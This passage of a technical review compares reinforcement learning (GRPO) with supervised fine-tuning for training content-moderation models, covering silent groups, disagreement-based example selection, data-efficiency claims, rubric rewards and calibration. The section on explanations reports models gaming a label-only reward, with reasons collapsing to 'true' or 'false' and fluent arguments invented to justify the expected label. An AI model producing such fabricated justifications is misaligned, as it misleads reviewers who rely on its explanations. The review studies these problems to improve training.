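3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
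4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update stops the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose the model writes four answers about a post that violates the policy, and three of them correctly label it a violation. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also reinforces the reasons that led to the right label.

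If all four answers give the same label, the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the post. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group. Silent groups are common in classification because there are few possible labels. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a study of text classification, the sampled answers disagreed on only 21.9% of examples. The method in *DAPO* (2025) discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

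### RL before and after large amounts of SFT

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For RL, they used a small set of high-quality examples, 661 for Task1 and 200 for Task3, and they varied the amount of data used for SFT beforehand.

RL without SFT often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands of examples. Adding RL after SFT on a few thousand examples typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. This gain shrank as the number of SFT examples grew into the tens of thousands.

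The researchers attribute the smaller gain to heavy SFT, which they say ties the model to the patterns it has learned, so it no longer tries other lines of reasoning. A model that always gives the same answer also produces silent groups. But the gain could instead shrink because a model trained on that many labels has less left to learn. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 2 million training examples, in which GRPO after SFT helped most when the guard model explained its decision before giving the label. Before RL, giving the label first had generally worked at least as well.

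On Task2, RL after SFT raised the share of correct answers from 72% to 82%. Liu and colleagues suspect that RL mostly makes a model more likely to choose an answer it could already produce. This is almost certainly true in a yes/no task, where the model can already produce either answer. However, when they sampled 32 answers per post, at least half were correct for 77% of posts with the SFT model and 83% after RL. RL therefore made the model's answers more consistent and also corrected its answers on some posts that the SFT model usually got wrong.

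### Training on self-disagreement

Since silent groups teach nothing, the researchers tried removing them in advance. They had Qwen3-8B answer each of the 677 Task1 examples six times, at three levels of randomness. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement example if the answers were mixed. They then ran GRPO on different subsets:

| Training examples | Number | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
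|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The model trained on the 61 disagreement examples was as good as the one trained on all 677. That fits the way GRPO works, because most of the other examples would have produced groups of answers with identical rewards, which provide no training signal. But six answers are a small sample, so some examples that seem easy are still useful for training. If the model gets a post right 90% of the time, there is a 53% chance that six answers will all be right, but only about a 0.1% chance that 64 will.

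The reported sizes don't add up. The text lists 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples, for a total of 703. The combined subset of disagreement and easy examples should therefore have 627, but the table has 601. Both totals are off by 26, so a single mistake in the number of easy or disagreement examples would explain both. The result still holds because the disagreement set is tiny either way.

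Liu and colleagues also say that removing hard examples consistently improves performance, but their table shows F1 falling from 0.87 to 0.86 when only those are removed. Other teams seek out hard examples. *BLM-Guard* (2026), on moderating adverts, describes collecting those that the model got wrong in all four attempts. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) favours hard examples when a team can afford to label only a tenth of its data, although its hardest tenth can include examples that the model sometimes gets right. Sreedhar and colleagues, by contrast, left out examples that their model never got right, in case the labels were wrong.

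A more serious gap is that Meta's researchers report no run on 61 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear whether disagreement made the examples they used valuable or whether a random sample of that size would have been enough.

If disagreement is what matters, the method could save a lot of work, because finding disagreement requires no labels. A team could run the model several times on unlabelled posts and send reviewers only the posts that get mixed answers. OpenAI used a similar idea in 2022 when it selected posts with scores near 0.5.

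The reviewers would still be needed. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tried training on 2,000 unlabelled memes on which the model's answers differed, using its majority answer as the label. This slightly improved a model for Arabic propaganda memes. But the share of hateful memes found by a model for English memes fell from 72.9% to 64.4%, because training reinforced its existing tendency to answer "not hateful".

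### Where the factor of 100 comes from

Meta's main claim is that RL can be up to 100 times as data-efficient as SFT. The researchers combined two experiments to get this figure. In the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they estimated that RL needed about a tenth as much data as SFT. In the disagreement experiment with Qwen3-8B, 61 examples worked as well as 677, a further factor of 11. The second experiment covers only Task1 and includes no SFT model, so the researchers did not measure the hundredfold difference directly.

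The tenfold saving may not come from RL alone either. Liu and colleagues chose the RL examples the same way as their ground-truth examples. The RL examples probably had better labels than the tens of thousands used for SFT, and they resembled the test data more closely. At Google, Krause and Chang replaced far larger datasets with expert labels on well-chosen ads, without any RL. Fine-tuning Meta's model with SFT on the same few hundred examples would show how much data quality contributed, but Liu and colleagues don't describe such a run.

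The comparison also depends on how well each method was set up. On Task1, R@P90 rose from 0.18 to 0.81 when the team increased the RL batch size from 128 to 1,024. It also rose from 0.17 to 0.65 when the model wrote 64 answers per post instead of eight, though the same change on Task2 raised it only from 0.53 to 0.62. These effects are larger than most of the differences between SFT and RL. Liu and colleagues report no similar search for the best SFT settings.

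In the disagreement results, Qwen3-8B has an F1 of at most 0.61 on Task1, well below the 0.87 it reached here with all 677 examples. Differences in setup might also explain this gap, but the researchers don't comment on it.

RL needs fewer labels than SFT but much more computation. In Meta's tests, RL performance rose sharply at about 2.4 billion training tokens and then levelled off. One pass of SFT over 20,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would use 40 million tokens. Paying for the extra computation may be worthwhile if the alternative is to wait months for reviewers to label more data.

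### Comparisons on the same examples

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, made a cleaner comparison at Amazon's cloud division. They trained three Qwen3 models on the same 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation set, using either SFT on the labels or GRPO. They tested the models on the rest of the set:

| | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, RL | Calibration error, SFT | Calibration error, RL |
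|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 83.7% | 87.8% | 3.5% | 12.2% |
| 4B | 87.5% | 89.0% | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| 8B | 88.1% | 88.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |

RL was more accurate than SFT, but its lead shrank from four points to less than one as the models grew. On XSTest, whose prompts come from another source, RL also led by about four points for the smallest model, but the largest model did slightly better with SFT. Only the RL models wrote reasons before answering, so part of their lead may come from reasoning at deployment.

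With only 500 examples, a method that needs a hundredth of the data should have had a much larger advantage. This suggests that a team shouldn't expect a similar reduction in data on every moderation task. It doesn't refute Meta's result, because deciding whether a prompt is safe may be simpler than applying Meta's policies step by step.

Kmainasi and colleagues found that RL alone did worse than SFT. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,500 English memes and 4,007 Arabic ones. Their SFT data also included explanations and step-by-step reasons from stronger models, which gave SFT more to learn from. The scores are macro-F1:

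| | English hateful memes | Arabic propaganda memes |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| SFT with reasons | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SFT, then RL with a length reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Classification head, best model | 0.77 | 0.59 |

On the Arabic memes, RL alone was as accurate as SFT (70.9% against 70.3%), so its low macro-F1 must come from the rarer classes. A reward for correct labels counts every meme equally, so rare classes have little effect on training. The problem would be worse with ordinary traffic, where a model that always answers "no violation" would get nearly all the possible reward and produce only silent groups.

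The classification head, which doesn't write reasons, almost matched the best model on the Arabic memes. Its accuracy was higher, at up to 76.6% compared with 72.6%. A platform that doesn't need explanations would find it hard to justify the extra training and slower responses on this task.

Very little SFT may be enough to prepare a model for RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO alone reached 35.0% accuracy on a reasoning task. GRPO after SFT on eight examples reached 69.3%, even though the researchers had deliberately corrupted the reasoning in those examples. The examples apparently taught the model what an answer should look like, and RL then improved its accuracy. A model's accuracy after SFT did not correlate significantly with its accuracy after RL.

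#### The method or the choice of examples

If GRPO learns mainly from examples with mixed answers, SFT might do as well when trained on those examples. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested this on image recognition. Much as Meta did, they sorted training images by whether a model got all, some or none of eight attempts right. They then ran SFT separately on an equal number of images from each group.

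SFT on hard images raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 7.1 points on similar images but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic versions of the same objects. SFT on images with mixed answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points on similar images and 1.4 points on artistic versions. When Lu and colleagues removed the hard images from a larger training set, SFT did better than GRPO on out-of-distribution data and took less computation. They conclude that RL generalises better than ordinary SFT because it ignores hard examples.

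*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found the opposite on a counting task. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes several answers and then goes through SFT on the correct ones. Both methods used the same prompts and learned from the model's own answers, but GRPO did better by 8 to 11 points. Selecting prompts that the model sometimes got right didn't help rejection sampling. One difference is that GRPO also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely.

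Both studies cover tasks with clear right answers, so neither settles the question for moderation. Still, their results give a team with a small set of expert labels reason to try SFT on the disagreement examples, an easy experiment, before building an RL system.

### Reasons that shrink or fit the label

RL can degrade a model's explanations. When Meta rewarded only correct labels and not the explanations for them, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and eventually the model wrote little more than "true" or "false". Kmainasi and colleagues saw the same pattern, especially on the Arabic memes, where answers got shorter while the reward went up.

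Liu and colleagues found that performance soon stopped rising with this reward. Short explanations take less compute to produce, which would be an advantage if accuracy kept improving.

The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised model to check the explanations. Factual errors appeared to become less common during training, mainly because the explanations got shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong. A model trained with RL alone increasingly ignored instructions and wrote unstructured or off-topic text. SFT before RL prevented this, but the model then made more factual errors. It wrote well-organised arguments for the expected label, but the arguments had no basis in the content or the policy.

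A reward based on the label can't prevent this, because an invented argument gets the same reward as a sound one if the label is right. A compiler can catch some programming mistakes, but no similar automatic check exists for a moderation argument.

Meta's remedy is to add three more terms to the reward, each with the same weight as the correct label. One rewards the required format and another rewards explanations within a target length. The last comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model or human annotations use to judge the explanation. For a task that involves matching profiles, for instance, the judge checks whether the explanation compares the two profile pictures correctly. These are the F1 scores on Task1:

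| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Longer explanations alone did not improve Qwen3-8B's F1, but judging the content of the explanations raised it by 12 points. The uncertainty is large, with intervals of 0.41 to 0.58 for the first score and 0.51 to 0.71 for the last.

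The rubric also complicates the claim about data efficiency. A strong judge gives the model feedback on how to apply the policy, which is supervision beyond the labels. If the RL runs in the data comparison used such a judge, the model learned from that feedback as well as from the few hundred labels. Liu and colleagues don't specify which rewards those runs used.

With equal weights, an answer with the wrong label can still receive up to three quarters of the reward if the judge scores its argument well, so the judge's quality matters a great deal.

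### Scores close to 0 and 1

Meta's RL models also have the problem that Chegini and colleagues found at Apple, where writing out reasons before the label pushed scores close to 0 or 1. The reasons already contain the model's conclusion, so the model only has to copy it into the label.

Yaldiz and colleagues replaced models' reasons with reasons from other examples that led to the opposite label. On OpenAI's moderation set, the models switched to the opposite label in 92% to 100% of cases and were still almost certain of it. Their confidence reflected the content of the reasons, whether or not the reasons fitted the prompt.

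RL isn't the only cause of overconfidence. The Apple team had used SFT, and even Qwen3 models without further training gave their label a probability above 99% in at least 94% of sampled answers on OpenAI's set. But RL can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised a model's average confidence on maths problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong.

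Scores this extreme make it hard to set a threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 posts scores of almost exactly 1, and 120 of them are harmless. Precision is 88%. If no threshold can separate the harmless posts from the violations, R@P90 is close to zero, even though the model has found 880 violations. If 30 of the harmless posts scored below the threshold, precision would rise to 90.7% and all 880 violations would count toward R@P90.

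This may help explain the large gain from Meta's reflection step. The model gives a first decision, answers several smaller questions about the content, such as whether it includes a web address, and then gives a final decision. The score comes from the final decision. On Task3, this raised R@P90 from 0.05 to 0.59, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose only from 0.77 to 0.89. The method improved the ranking of posts, but R@P90 alone overstates the improvement. It is also unclear why the final decision is less extreme, since the model has already written down its first one.

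Meta's other method is to sample several explanations for each post and average the scores. If three of four explanations lead to "violation" with near certainty, the post gets a score of about 0.75. On Task2, this raised R@P90 by up to 0.05 compared with a single answer written without randomness. A single answer sampled with randomness already gained 0.03, so averaging itself added at most 0.02, which is small given that the model has to write several explanations per post. The gains levelled off at four samples.

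Yaldiz and colleagues instead changed the training, keeping GRPO for the reasons but giving the label its own loss. This loss pushes the label's probability towards 1 if the answer is right, and pushes the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" towards 0.5 each if it is wrong, so the model learns to be less certain after reasoning that tends to lead to mistakes. Calibration error on OpenAI's set fell from 10.7–12.2% to 7.1–8.7%, with almost no change in accuracy, but SFT without reasons still had the lowest calibration error there.

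A team that can't retrain its model can ask for more certainty in the prompt. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised the share of harmful ToxicChat prompts it found from 21.5% to 40.1%, with the threshold set to flag no more than 1% of harmless ones. Turning off the reasoning generally worked even better across the datasets they tested.
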